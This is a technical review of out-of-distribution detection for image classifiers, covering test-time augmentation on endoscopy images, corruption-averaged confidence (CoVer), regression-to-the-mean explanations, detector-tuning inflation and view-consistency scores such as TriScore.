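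They also tried histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's pixel values more evenly over the available range. It raised FPR95 to 46.88% for the maximum logit and 30.00% for ViM, but improved AUROC to 86.43% and 90.36%. They describe it as harmful for both scores, which is true only of FPR95. A horizontal flip, which they count among the helpful transforms, gave AUROCs of 86.43% and 89.84%.

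### The drift measurements

To show that transforms cause the predicted drift, Pokhrel and colleagues report the outliers' mean ViM score before and after applying both flips. The mean rose from 6.70 to 9.41, where a higher score means a less familiar image.

The paper gives no corresponding means for familiar images, so these figures can't show that the gap widened. It also doesn't name the network used, which matters because the same two flips raised ViM's AUROC by 0.72 points on ResNet-18 and lowered it by 0.87 on ViT-Small.

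The maximum-logit figures are even harder to interpret. The paper presents the rise in the outliers' mean from 5.98 to 6.03 as a move away from the familiar images. But a plain maximum logit is larger for more familiar images, so the rise would be a move towards them. If the researchers had reversed the sign first, the largest of the three logits would have averaged about −6, which is unlikely for an ordinary classifier.

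A follow-up that December, *NCDD* (Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024), did report means for both groups, using a new score and no transforms. One version of the score was minus the distance to the nearest class average in feature space. Its mean was −0.16 for familiar images and −0.64 for outliers, a gap of 0.48, and its FPR95 was 33.50%. Adding the distances to the other class averages nearly doubled the gap, to 0.94, but lowered FPR95 only to 32.42%. Having both means for the flips would therefore not have settled the question.

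### Choosing the best of seven

*TTA-OOD* reports one training run per network and no error bars. It doesn't mention a separate set of images for choosing the transform, and it highlights the best results on the test set. Selecting results this way tends to show an improvement even when there is none.

If no transform had any real effect, the eight versions of the test set (the original and seven altered ones) would differ only by chance, and each would be equally likely to have the highest AUROC. At least one transform would then beat the original seven times in eight, or in an average of 10.5 of the 12 pairings of a score with a network. In the paper, this happens in 11 pairings, with the Mahalanobis score on ViT-Small as the only exception.

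Chance could also explain the size of the gains for MSP on ResNet-18. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, an AUROC near 88% measured on 600 familiar images and 5,000 outliers has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing versions of the same images cancels much of this error. But if the errors of the eight AUROC values have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the best of seven useless transforms will still beat the original by about 0.3 points on average. The paper's largest gain for MSP on ResNet-18 was 0.42 points.

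FPR95 is noisier because its threshold depends on about 30 familiar images, the lowest-scoring 5%. In the same normal model, a threshold that accepts 95% of a sample of 600 familiar images typically has a true acceptance rate about 0.9 points above or below 95%, which changes the share of accepted outliers by three or four points. ViM's six-point improvement on ViT-Small is larger than that, so chance is a less convincing explanation.

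The 600 familiar images may also carry less information than 600 independent ones. Asare and colleagues found identical images under different file names in the earlier Kvasir release, and the dataset has no patient identifiers, so researchers can't ensure that each patient's images stay on one side of the split.

The paper's tables allow a rough check of whether a transform chosen on one network suits the other. If we take the transform with the highest AUROC on ResNet-18 for each score and apply it to ViT-Small, AUROC falls for all six. In the other direction, it falls for five and stays the same for MSP. This check can't replace a set of held-out images, because a transform might suit one architecture and not another. But these results give an engineer with a third network little basis for choosing a transform.

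Held-out outliers are hard to get when the goal is to detect unseen diseases. *NCDD* tuned its score on synthetic outliers, made by overwriting a rectangle in a familiar image with random values and adding speckle noise. An engineer could choose a transform in the same way, although one that exposes random rectangles might not help detect oesophagitis. Researchers can at least disclose how many options they tried. In *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, Szabó, Weltsch and Ádámné-Major (2026) report that they chose their best detector from about 34 configurations, and they divide the usual significance threshold by 34 to account for the search.

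*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group of researchers, suggests how much the results vary between experiments. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on the same three landmarks, with the same learning rate and the same number of images and epochs. Neither set of figures in this table involves a transform.

| Score on ResNet-18 | AUROC / FPR95 in *TTA-OOD* | AUROC / FPR95 in *NERO* |
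|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.57 / 33.06 | 90.30 / 41.72 |
| Energy | 86.00 / 43.28 | 88.85 / 52.36 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.58 / 33.06 | 84.05 / 54.06 |
| ViM | 89.65 / 29.86 | 90.62 / 41.10 |

All four FPR95 values differ between the two experiments by more than eight points, while each flip and colour jitter changed every FPR95 on ResNet-18 by less than five points. Random variation in training may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments may also have used different splits or implementations of the scores. A transform could still have a stable effect on networks with different baseline FPR95 values, but showing that would take several training runs.

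### The green inset

Many Kvasir images contain a green picture-in-picture showing the endoscope's position in the bowel. Simula warns users to handle it with care. Asare and colleagues found it in 96.6% of the caecum images in the earlier release and in none of the pylorus or Z-line images. Among the outlier classes, it appeared in about 70% of images in each of the two dyed classes, 50.2% of polyp images, 22.0% of ulcerative colitis images and no oesophagitis images.

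A network trained on the three landmarks can therefore learn to associate a green inset with "caecum", and may then confidently give that label to a polyp image with the same inset. In the example that Asare and colleagues show, a vertical flip would move the inset from the lower-left corner to the upper left, where it rarely or never appears in the training images. Detection would improve if this reduced confidence in "caecum" more for polyp images than for real caecum images, whose tissue also supports the label. This benefit would depend on a quirk of the dataset and would disappear at a hospital whose images have no inset.

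Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on *TTA-OOD*, but some networks do appear to depend on the inset. When Asare and colleagues blacked it out, the accuracy of MobileViT-S, a small transformer, fell from 96.6% to 87.2% on the affected images. ViT-B/16, a larger relative of ViT-Small, lost 4.0 points and ResNet-50 lost 1.3, but neither loss was statistically significant. Repeating the flips with the inset masked in both training and test images would show how much of the flips' effect depends on the inset.

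### Later work

Szabó and colleagues tested similar transforms on computer-rendered pictures of animals, but averaged each score over ten random crops, flips and mild colour changes. AUROC fell for every detector, and the Mahalanobis score lost the most, 12.1 points on average. They attribute its loss to having fitted it to features of untransformed images, and suggest refitting it to transformed ones, but did not try this. The same mismatch could explain why the Mahalanobis score lost AUROC under all seven transforms on ViT-Small, although it gained under five on ResNet-18.

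*Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026), a paper on outlining organs in medical scans, warns that flipping images at inference may worsen the results of networks that were not trained on flipped images. *TTA-OOD* does not state which augmentations were used to train its networks. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* found that test-time augmentation usually lowered classification accuracy on other medical images.

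No one appears to have independently replicated *TTA-OOD*. *NCDD* and *NERO* both went back to scoring the untransformed image, and neither compared its new score with using flips or colour jitter. Both added a second endoscopy dataset, GastroVision, which leaves far more room for improvement than Kvasir: MSP with ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of only 69.82% in *NCDD* and 66.93% in *NERO*. The tables in *TTA-OOD* conflict with its claim that these transforms consistently help. A vertical flip may still lower ViM's FPR95, but testing this would require choosing that combination in advance and retraining the networks several times.

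## Averaging confidence over corrupted copies of an image

CoVer (Confidence aVerage) averages the original image's score with the scores of corrupted copies, whereas *TTA-OOD* discards the original's score. Zhang and colleagues published the method in October 2024 in *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* and tested it mainly with the thousand ImageNet classes as the in-distribution classes.

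### The procedure

The copies come from 18 corruptions, including blur, fog, noise and reduced contrast, most of which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 to test the robustness of classifiers. Each has five severities, which gives 90 options. An engineer picks N of them, passes the original and the N copies through the unchanged network, and averages the scores:

S_CoVer(x) = [S(x) + S(c₁(x)) + … + S(c_N(x))] / (N + 1)

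Here c₁(x) is the first corrupted copy, and S is MSP by default. CoVer averages the views' scores rather than their class probabilities, so it applies no penalty when the views disagree about the class.

Many of the experiments use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The engineer writes a caption for each familiar class, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector and each caption's. The baseline score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), is the MSP computed with these similarities as the logits. CLIP's training data probably included many of the outlier classes, so an outlier here is an image of a class missing from the engineer's list, whether or not CLIP was trained on that class.

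Saturation, which hides changes in MSP near 1, does not arise in these CLIP experiments because cosine similarities can't exceed 1 and Zhang and colleagues use a temperature of 1. If the top class has a similarity of 0.30 and the other 999 have 0.15, MSP is 0.00116, barely above the minimum of 0.001. In this range, MSP is almost a linear function of the top similarity.

### Confidence mutation

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of a corruption c on an image as the drop in its score, S(x) − S(c(x)). They divided ImageNet photographs and outliers from iNaturalist, a nature dataset, into high-confidence and low-confidence groups, then sharply reduced the contrast of every image. High-confidence outliers lost more confidence than low-confidence ImageNet photographs. The paper defines "confidence mutation" as a larger average drop for outliers than for in-distribution images with similar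 original scores.

Averaging can separate a familiar image from an outlier even when their original scores are the same. Suppose both score 0.70. If corruption lowers the familiar image's score to 0.65 and the outlier's to 0.40, the averages of their original and corrupted scores are 0.675 and 0.55.

Even when confidence mutation occurs, outliers may not lose more confidence overall than familiar images, because many familiar images start with high scores and some of those scores drop sharply under corruption. The paper's appendix assumes that averaging lowers the mean score of familiar images more than that of outliers, which narrows the gap between the groups. It argues that FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted when 95% of familiar images pass) still falls because the scores of familiar images become less spread out.

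The appendix's proof of this has an error. It sets the threshold at the score that 95% of familiar images fall below, although the detector needs the score that 95% of them exceed. As a result, its formula makes a narrower gap look beneficial. For normally distributed scores, the correct formula is

FPR95 = Φ[(μ_out − μ_in + 1.645σ_in) / σ_out]

FPR95 rises as the gap narrows and falls as σ_in decreases. If averaging reduces σ_in from 0.15 to 0.12 and leaves σ_out unchanged, FPR95 improves only if the gap narrows by less than 0.049. Averaging can therefore improve FPR95 under the appendix's assumptions, but they do not guarantee that it will.

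### Results on ImageNet

The table gives averages over four outlier datasets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. ReAct clips unusually large activations. ASH-B removes the smaller activations in a late layer and sets the rest to a constant, while ASH-S scales up the ones it keeps. NegLabel compares an image with both the familiar class names and a large set of other words. These "negative labels" come from WordNet, a lexical database, according to *NegRefine* (2025), which modifies NegLabel.

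| Score | Network | AUROC, original | AUROC, CoVer | FPR95, original | FPR95, CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 81.99 | 83.97 | 66.95 | 61.41 |
| Energy | ResNet-50 | 86.17 | 87.91 | 58.41 | 54.51 |
| ReAct | ResNet-50 | 92.95 | 94.48 | 31.43 | 25.51 |
| ASH-B | ResNet-50 | 90.91 | 93.56 | 39.04 | 26.53 |
| ASH-S | ResNet-50 | 95.14 | 95.40 | 22.74 | 21.83 |
| MCM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.76 | 92.45 | 42.73 | 34.88 |
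| NegLabel | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 94.10 | 95.39 | 26.11 | 24.01 |

The gain depends heavily on the scoring method. ASH-B improved by 2.65 points of AUROC and ASH-S by only 0.26, although both reshape activations in the same network and use the same two brightened copies. On Textures, CoVer made ASH-S slightly worse, raising its FPR95 from 11.88% to 13.92%.

For MCM, another table in the paper lists CoVer's AUROC as 92.10% on the same network and datasets, and the paper contains no explanation for the difference from 92.45%. The lower figure is still a gain of 1.34 points. On six other networks that match images with text, CoVer raised MCM's AUROC by 0.39 to 1.84 points.

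The AUROC gains are close to zero when the outliers resemble the familiar classes. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP on small subsets of ImageNet that contain related classes, such as dogs in one and wolves in another. With ImageNet-10 as the familiar set and ImageNet-20 as the outliers, AUROC rose from 98.60% to 98.68%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 97.69% to 97.60%. Both baselines were already close to perfect, but AUROC also fell in a harder test, from 86.50% to 86.38%, with ImageNet-100 as the familiar set and ImageNet-10 as the outliers. FPR95 improved in all three tests, but only from 66.18% to 65.55% in the last. On NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-outlier datasets, CoVer raised the AUROC of ASH on ResNet-50 from 82.26% to 82.80%.

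NegLabel's average also does not show its large loss on SUN, where FPR95 rose from 20.95% to 28.84%. On Places, another scene dataset, FPR95 fell from 36.45% to 25.65%.

The original NegLabel score exponentiates an image's similarity to each label, then takes the familiar names' share of the total. CoVer's version always takes the familiar names' similarities from the original image and uses the corrupted copies only for the negative labels, rather than averaging complete scores. If corruption weakens an outlier's match with a correct negative label, the familiar names' share rises and the outlier looks more familiar. This could explain the loss on SUN, but the paper does not test it, and the same formula helped on Places.

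### Corruption type, severity and number of copies

Zhang and colleagues scored CLIP on single corrupted copies at the highest severity, and all 18 corruptions gave a lower AUROC than the original images, which scored 90.76%. Brightness came closest at 89.21%, while reduced contrast reached 74.20% and Gaussian noise only 61.41%.

Averaging the low-contrast copy with the original gives an AUROC of 91.77%. The paper presents this as a gain of 17.57 points over the corrupted copy alone, but the gain over the original alone is only 1.01 points. At this severity, only five of the 18 corruptions improve on the original's AUROC when averaged with it: brightness, fog, contrast, defocus blur and saturation.

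The table shows the AUROC of MCM when its score is averaged over the original image and one corrupted copy. Milder corruptions are less likely to lower the AUROC. At the lowest severity, at least 13 of the 18 corruptions give a higher AUROC than the original image alone.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 91.11 | 91.33 | 91.80 | 92.32 | 91.77 |
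| Fog | 91.45 | 91.59 | 91.76 | 91.71 | 91.77 |
| Defocus blur | 91.70 | 91.81 | 91.61 | 91.27 | 90.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.74 | 90.81 | 90.82 | 90.25 | 89.97 |
| Spatter | 91.03 | 90.73 | 90.47 | 89.65 | 89.43 |
| Elastic distortion | 91.15 | 90.12 | 90.02 | 89.15 | 87.05 |

Spatter covers parts of the image with simulated splashes, and elastic distortion warps its shapes. Both help detection slightly at severity 1 but hurt it from severity 2 onwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the corruptions damaging the object itself, which lowers the scores of familiar images too.

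The best corruption also depends on the outliers. Severe impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist from 30.95% to 22.70% but raised it on SUN from 37.57% to 50.09%. Testing only on iNaturalist would therefore make this corruption look effective.

Adding more copies has little effect when the first already works well. At severity 1, one copy with defocus blur gives an AUROC of 91.70%. Adding copies with motion blur, fog, Gaussian blur, saturation and brightness, one after another, gives 91.66%, 91.82%, 91.67%, 91.75% and 91.78%. Extra copies help more when the first is weak. At severity 2, the AUROC for a sequence that starts with brightness rises from 91.11% with one copy to 91.99% with six. This fits the variance formula for averaged scores, in which correlated views soon stop adding information.

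The lower of the two reported MCM results, 92.10%, uses 12 corrupted copies, which requires 13 passes through the network. A single copy with contrast at severity 4 reaches 92.32% with two passes. The extra computation may therefore bring no improvement, but the comparison uses the test datasets, so it does not show that contrast is the right choice in general.

### The high-frequency explanation

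Zhang and colleagues explain confidence mutation through an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The researchers suggest that familiar images contain class information at low frequencies, which common corruptions mostly leave alone. An overconfident outlier lacks this information, so its score depends on misleading fine detail and falls when corruption disturbs that detail. Their evidence is mainly heat maps and frequency-filtered versions of selected images, and they call this support tentative.

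The corruption they use to illustrate it is a poor fit. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the difference between original and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Contrast and fog corruptions mainly changed low frequencies, while noise and many blurs had relatively more effect on high ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) classifies these corruptions the same way.

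Reducing contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's average. Apart from rounding and clipping, this shrinks all frequencies above zero by the same factor, so it weakens high-frequency features, such as fine detail, no more than lower-frequency ones. CoVer's results don't follow the frequency ranking either. Mild defocus blur works well, as the explanation predicts, but Gaussian noise barely helps at any of the five severities, and fog helps at all of them.

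Classifiers can also depend on fine detail to recognize familiar images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images containing only high frequencies, and these classifiers still exceeded 50% accuracy using features nearly invisible to people. Adding noise at any but the lowest frequencies caused networks trained on ordinary images to make many more errors. The explanation therefore holds only if confidence depends on high-frequency detail more for outliers than for familiar images with the same score, and the paper does not measure this across whole datasets.

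### Regression towards the mean

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. It could produce confidence mutation even if corruption affected both groups in the same way. An image's score depends partly on accidents such as framing and lighting, so an outlier may score unusually high and a familiar image unusually low. Scoring each image again on a copy that changes some of these accidents will tend to bring its score back towards the mean of its own group.

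Suppose the original and corrupted scores have the same spread within a group, a correlation of ρ and a straight-line relationship. Among images with an original score of a, the expected drop is

D + (1 − ρ)(a − μ)

where μ is the group's mean original score and D is its average drop. Take familiar images with a mean of 0.80, outliers with a mean of 0.60, a correlation of 0.7, and an average drop of 0.10 in both groups. At an original score of 0.70, an outlier is above its group's mean and loses 0.13 on average. A familiar image is below its group's mean and loses only 0.07. This is confidence mutation, although the corruption is no more harmful to outliers.

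Subtracting one expected drop from the other gives

extra drop for outliers = (D_out − D_in) + (1 − ρ)(μ_in − μ_out)

The second term is 0.06 in the example, so outliers could lose more confidence than familiar images with the same score, even if familiar images lost up to 0.06 more on average. This would make confidence mutation consistent with the appendix's assumption that mean confidence falls further for familiar images.

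This effect is well known in other fields. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, describes corrections that shrink a patient's first measurement towards the population mean according to its correlation with the second. *Regressive research* describes a similar problem in psychology, where researchers use a noisy test to select participants who seem unaware of a stimulus. If the test were no better than chance, the selected group would still perform well on another task, and the researchers would wrongly attribute that performance to unconscious processing.

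CoVer's gains would still be real if they came from regression towards the mean. When two images tie on the original score, the second score still tends to be higher for the familiar one, and averaging uses that information. In the example, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.20, averaging raises AUROC from 78.8% to 80.7% purely by reducing noise. If regression explains the gains, though, engineers should look for views with independent errors rather than corruptions that degrade high frequencies.

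Noise reduction may not explain the whole gain. At severity 5, confidence scores from contrast-corrupted images have an AUROC of 74.20% alone and 91.77% when averaged with scores from the originals. If the scores were normally distributed and corruption changed their spread by the same factor for in-distribution images and outliers, this result would require original and corrupted scores to have a correlation of at most about 0.2 within each group. That seems low for two versions of the same photograph. Either severe contrast loss almost completely changes how images within each group rank by confidence, or the scores are far from normal, or corruption affects outliers differently from in-distribution images.

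The paper reports no within-group correlations, but anyone with the scores could calculate them. If the extra drop for outliers were close to (1 − ρ) times the gap, little of it would need a frequency explanation. Another useful test would be to compare corruption with small shifts or mirror flips, which remove little fine detail.

### Choosing corruptions on one outlier dataset

CoVer has no rule for choosing corruptions when no outliers are available. Zhang and colleagues chose them separately for each score, using the house-number photographs in SVHN as a validation set. With MSP on ResNet-50, they kept brightness, which raised AUROC on SVHN from 97.45% to 98.81%, and rejected snow, which lowered it to 89.43%. They used one corrupted copy for ReAct (contrast at severity 3), eight for DICE (which uses only some of the last layer's weights), and 12 for MCM.

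This is more careful than choosing the best transform on the test set, because SVHN is not one of the four test datasets. But SVHN's house numbers look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, so they are a weak guide to near outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that existing detectors' performance can vary considerably with the outlier dataset used to tune them.

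Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a tuned detector's gain carries over to new outliers. They fitted each detector once on half of an outlier dataset and once on different outlier datasets only, then tested both versions on the other half of the first dataset. They call the difference between the two AUROC values inflation, because a deployed detector will face outliers from sources it was not fitted on.

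The table shows averages over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 architectures. "Reported" results follow the usual practice, and "surviving" results come from a fit that excludes the test dataset. The single constant sets the weight of one term in a Mahalanobis-type score.

| What the engineer fits | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, surviving | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
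| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset's other half | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for the whole feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Weighting the whole feature vector appears to gain 9.78 points on ImageNet over a method with no fitting, but the gain falls to 2.52 points on out-of-distribution datasets that were not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14. Fitting on half of a dataset and testing on the other half does not reveal the problem, because both halves share whatever makes that dataset recognisable.

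For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive the lost separation as ‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ), where Δ is the displacement from the average familiar image to the average outlier in the test dataset, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. The lengths and angles account for how the features vary. When θ is 60°, half the separation is lost.

The number of fitted weights affects inflation less than whether the detector's inputs show which classes an outlier resembles. Lee and Kang fitted one detector to an image's distances from every ImageNet class in class order, and another to the same distances sorted by size. Inflation was 8.33 points with the distances in class order and 3.11 points with them sorted.

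They did not test transforms, but their results are fairly reassuring for CoVer. MSP does not depend on which class comes first, and CoVer learns no weights. CoVer's corruptions were also chosen on one dataset, and its gains held on four others. However, the exemption for a single constant does not automatically extend to CoVer, because choosing a combination from 90 corruptions allows far more freedom than choosing one constant. The evidence for the constant is also imperfect, since each benchmark's validation dataset is one of its test datasets.

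CoVer's appendix allows a rough version of the same split. For MCM with one corrupted copy, choosing the best of the 90 corruptions separately for each test dataset gives an average AUROC of 92.73%, a gain of 1.96 points over the original. If the corruption for each one is instead chosen by its performance on the other three datasets, the average is 91.59% and the gain shrinks by more than half, to 0.82 points.

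That estimate depends heavily on one near-tie. Contrast at severity 4 is chosen for three of the four datasets. For Textures, motion blur at severity 2 is chosen because it beats contrast by less than 0.01 points on average across the other three, yet the two differ by almost three points on Textures. Choosing contrast for Textures too would raise the surviving gain to 1.56 points. With so few outlier datasets, a tiny difference in the average can determine which corruption is chosen and how well the detector does on a new dataset.

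Using the same mild corruption for every score avoids having to tune it for each one. Zhang and colleagues added one copy of the image, corrupted with brightness at severity 1, to ReAct, DICE, ASH-B, MCM, NegLabel and CLIPN (a CLIP-based score that uses negated captions). AUROC rose for all six, by an average of 0.83 points, compared with 1.53 points for the corruptions chosen on SVHN. Brightness was already a frequent choice on SVHN, so this method still depends partly on outlier data.

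*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* proposes tuning detectors using only the classifier's training data, and reports consistent gains for detectors with many parameters. Lee and Kang used its method, which retrains the classifier on subsets of its own classes, to choose their detector's single constant on CIFAR-100. The chosen value varied tenfold between subsets, and the tuned detector did worse than the one with nothing to tune.

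## Measuring disagreement between views of the same image

CoVer averages confidence and ignores disagreement about the class, which a consistency score measures directly. The score relies on the assumption that a classifier recognises a familiar object whichever way the object faces, while its prediction for an unfamiliar object depends on details that a flip or crop may change.

### Early consistency scores

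Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, wanted to know how often a classifier would be right about other photographs of the same scene. They had neither those photographs nor the correct label. In place of the photographs, they used copies of the image that they had flipped, shifted, zoomed or changed in contrast. Their score is the average probability that the classifier gives, across the original and its copies, to the class it predicted for the original.

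Suppose the classifier outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for an image and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for its mirrored copy. The original's predicted class is the first, so the score is (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30. Averaging the probabilities and taking the largest would give 0.65, and averaging the two MSPs would give 0.675. Fixing the class lowers the score further when another class has the highest average probability. The score also depends on confidence, not just agreement, because an image with a top probability of 0.40 for the same class in every view scores 0.40.

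Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose transforms that imitate plausible photographs, so they avoided vertical flips and warned against mirroring the input of a digit classifier. They counted both outliers and familiar images that the classifier gets wrong as sources of error. On validation images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet, they reported state-of-the-art results at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) still uses a version of their average as a comparison score for 44 models.

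In *Anomaly Detection with Test Time Augmentation and Consistency Evaluation*, He, Teng and Yuan (2022) observed that a trained network's predictions for an image and its augmented versions agree more for familiar images than for outliers. They built a post-hoc detector, TTA-AD, on this difference. In tests on high-resolution images, with one dataset as the familiar set and another as the outliers, they reported detection comparable to or better than that of existing classifier-based methods, with 60–90% less running time. The saving must be over fairly slow detectors, since any consistency score needs at least two passes through the network and MSP needs one.

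He and colleagues traced the effect to what they call the remaining classes, which earlier methods had partly ignored. For example, a score based only on the label would miss the difference between two views that both produce "dog" when the second most likely class is "wolf" in one and "sofa" in the other.

The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes test-time augmentation as reliable for detecting contextual shift (roughly, images from an unrelated setting). It describes the method as unsatisfactory for semantic shift, where the setting is familiar but the class is new.

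### Comparing all the class probabilities

TriScore, the October 2026 detector of Gursoy and Mansard, provides a more recent test on ImageNet. One of its three parts, or branches, is a consistency score computed in four steps:

1. Pass the original image, its mirror image and a central crop through the classifier. The crop keeps 90% of the image's width and height and is then enlarged to the original size.
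2. Divide the logits by a temperature τ and apply softmax, which gives one list of class probabilities per view.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original's list and each of the other two.
4. Average the two divergences.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lists p and q is

JS(p, q) = H[(p + q)/2] − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

where H is the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero if the lists are identical and log 2, or 0.693, if they have no class in common. This is the disagreement measure from Xia and Bouganis's ensemble experiment, with two views in place of five networks. TriScore treats a large divergence as evidence of an outlier, so with larger scores meaning more familiar images, the consistency score is minus the average divergence.

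Gursoy and Mansard compare this with two simpler summaries. Label disagreement is whether the predicted class changes between views, and entropy variation is how much the entropy changes. The table shows all three for a three-class classifier that outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for the original image.

| Output for the other view | Does the label change? | Change in entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
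|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | No | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | No | 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | Yes | 0 | 0.147 |

Label disagreement misses the first two changes because the top class stays the same. Entropy variation misses the last two because it depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which classes they belong to, so swapping the top two classes does not affect it. Only the divergence detects all three changes. If the mirrored copy gave the first row and the crop gave the second, the average divergence would be 0.012 and the consistency score −0.012.

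Like MSP, the divergence saturates, so outliers that the classifier labels with high confidence can look consistent across views. With two classes, a fall in the logit margin from 3 to 1 gives a divergence of 0.050, but a fall from 8 to 6 gives only 0.0005.

The temperature τ can make this worse. Setting it to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which turns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). Gursoy and Mansard choose between 0.5 and 1 using only familiar images, picking the temperatures that leave TriScore's three branches least correlated.

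### Consistency as a detector by itself

The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, and the outliers from OpenOOD's two near and three far datasets. Gursoy and Mansard used four networks: the convolutional ResNet-50 and RegNet, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of network and outlier dataset. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers. The MSP row is calculated from the paper's results for individual datasets.

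| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 63.28 | 100.00 |
| Entropy variation | 72.38 | 72.33 |
| Jensen–Shannon consistency | 78.66 | 54.35 |
| Standard energy | 81.82 | 63.23 |
| MSP | 83.28 | 55.85 |
| Lead of the top logit over the average of the next four | 83.96 | 50.94 |

In Gursoy and Mansard's experiments, using all the class probabilities raised AUROC by more than 15 points over checking only the label. This supports He and colleagues' emphasis on the remaining classes, although the experiments did not include TTA-AD.

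Label disagreement has an FPR95 of 100% because it can take only a few values. With two transformed views, zero, one or two labels can change. More than 5% of outliers keep the same label in both views, so a threshold that catches 95% of outliers must include images with no label changes, and therefore flags every image.

Even the best consistency score had a lower AUROC than MSP, by 3.4 points on near outliers and 5.4 on far ones, although it needs three passes and MSP needs only one. Consistency did slightly better on FPR95, so its lower AUROC means it must catch fewer outliers than MSP at some stricter thresholds. This suggests that almost perfect agreement is good evidence that an image is familiar, while disagreement is weaker evidence that it is an outlier, because many familiar images also produce some disagreement.

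The stability of predictions on familiar images varies between networks. Cropping changed the predicted class of 13.7% of familiar images on ResNet-50 but only 4.8% on RegNet. Consistency also had its lowest average AUROC on ResNet-50 (74.2%) and its highest on RegNet (83.4%). Four networks are too few to establish a relationship, but a detector would plausibly work badly if the transforms often changed predictions on familiar images too.

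Consistency trailed MSP by 5.3 points on Textures and by 6.6 on OpenImage-O, a dataset of varied photographs. Textures are difficult for flips and crops because a mirrored or cropped brick wall looks much like the original, so a classifier that mistakes it for something else may make the same mistake in every view. Gursoy and Mansard list texture-like outliers among the problems that better transforms should address. But textures can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger on OpenImage-O.

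### The other two branches and the gate

TriScore combines consistency with an energy branch and a boundary branch. The energy branch first subtracts each class's average logit on familiar images, because some classes get high logits regardless of what the image shows. By itself, this correction lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 81.82% to 81.27%.

The boundary branch estimates how easily the prediction could change. It subtracts the average of the next four logits from the top logit, then computes the gradient of this lead with respect to the network's late features. Dividing the lead by the size of the gradient gives the approximate distance the features would have to move to remove the lead. A short distance indicates a fragile prediction, which counts as evidence of an outlier. The branch repeats this calculation for the original, mirrored and cropped views and averages the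 results.

The method then expresses each branch's output in standard deviations from its average on up to 5,000 familiar validation images. A rule called a gate weights the branches separately for each test image. It measures how far each branch's output exceeds a threshold in the direction that indicates an outlier. The threshold is the 90th percentile of familiar images for energy and the 70th for the other two branches. A branch with excess r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/0.6).

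If no branch exceeds its threshold, all three have equal weight. If only the consistency branch exceeds its threshold, by 1.2 standard deviations, it gets a weight of 79%. The weighting is designed this way because an image may be unusual in only one respect, and an equal average would dilute that signal.

### What consistency adds to the other branches

On ordinary outliers, adding consistency to energy raised the average AUROC from 80.8% to 81.5%. Adding consistency to energy and boundary together raised AUROC from 81.9% to 82.9% and lowered FPR95 from 58.9% to 53.5%. The gated version had the same FPR95 and a slightly lower AUROC of 82.7%.

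These averages hide a difference between the networks. The table shows each network's AUROC without the gate. Its values weight the near and far groups equally, following OpenOOD, whereas the previous table weighted each dataset equally.

| Network | Energy | Consistency | Energy and consistency | Energy and boundary | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
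| RegNet | 92.1 | 82.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| Swin-T | 77.3 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 81.7 |

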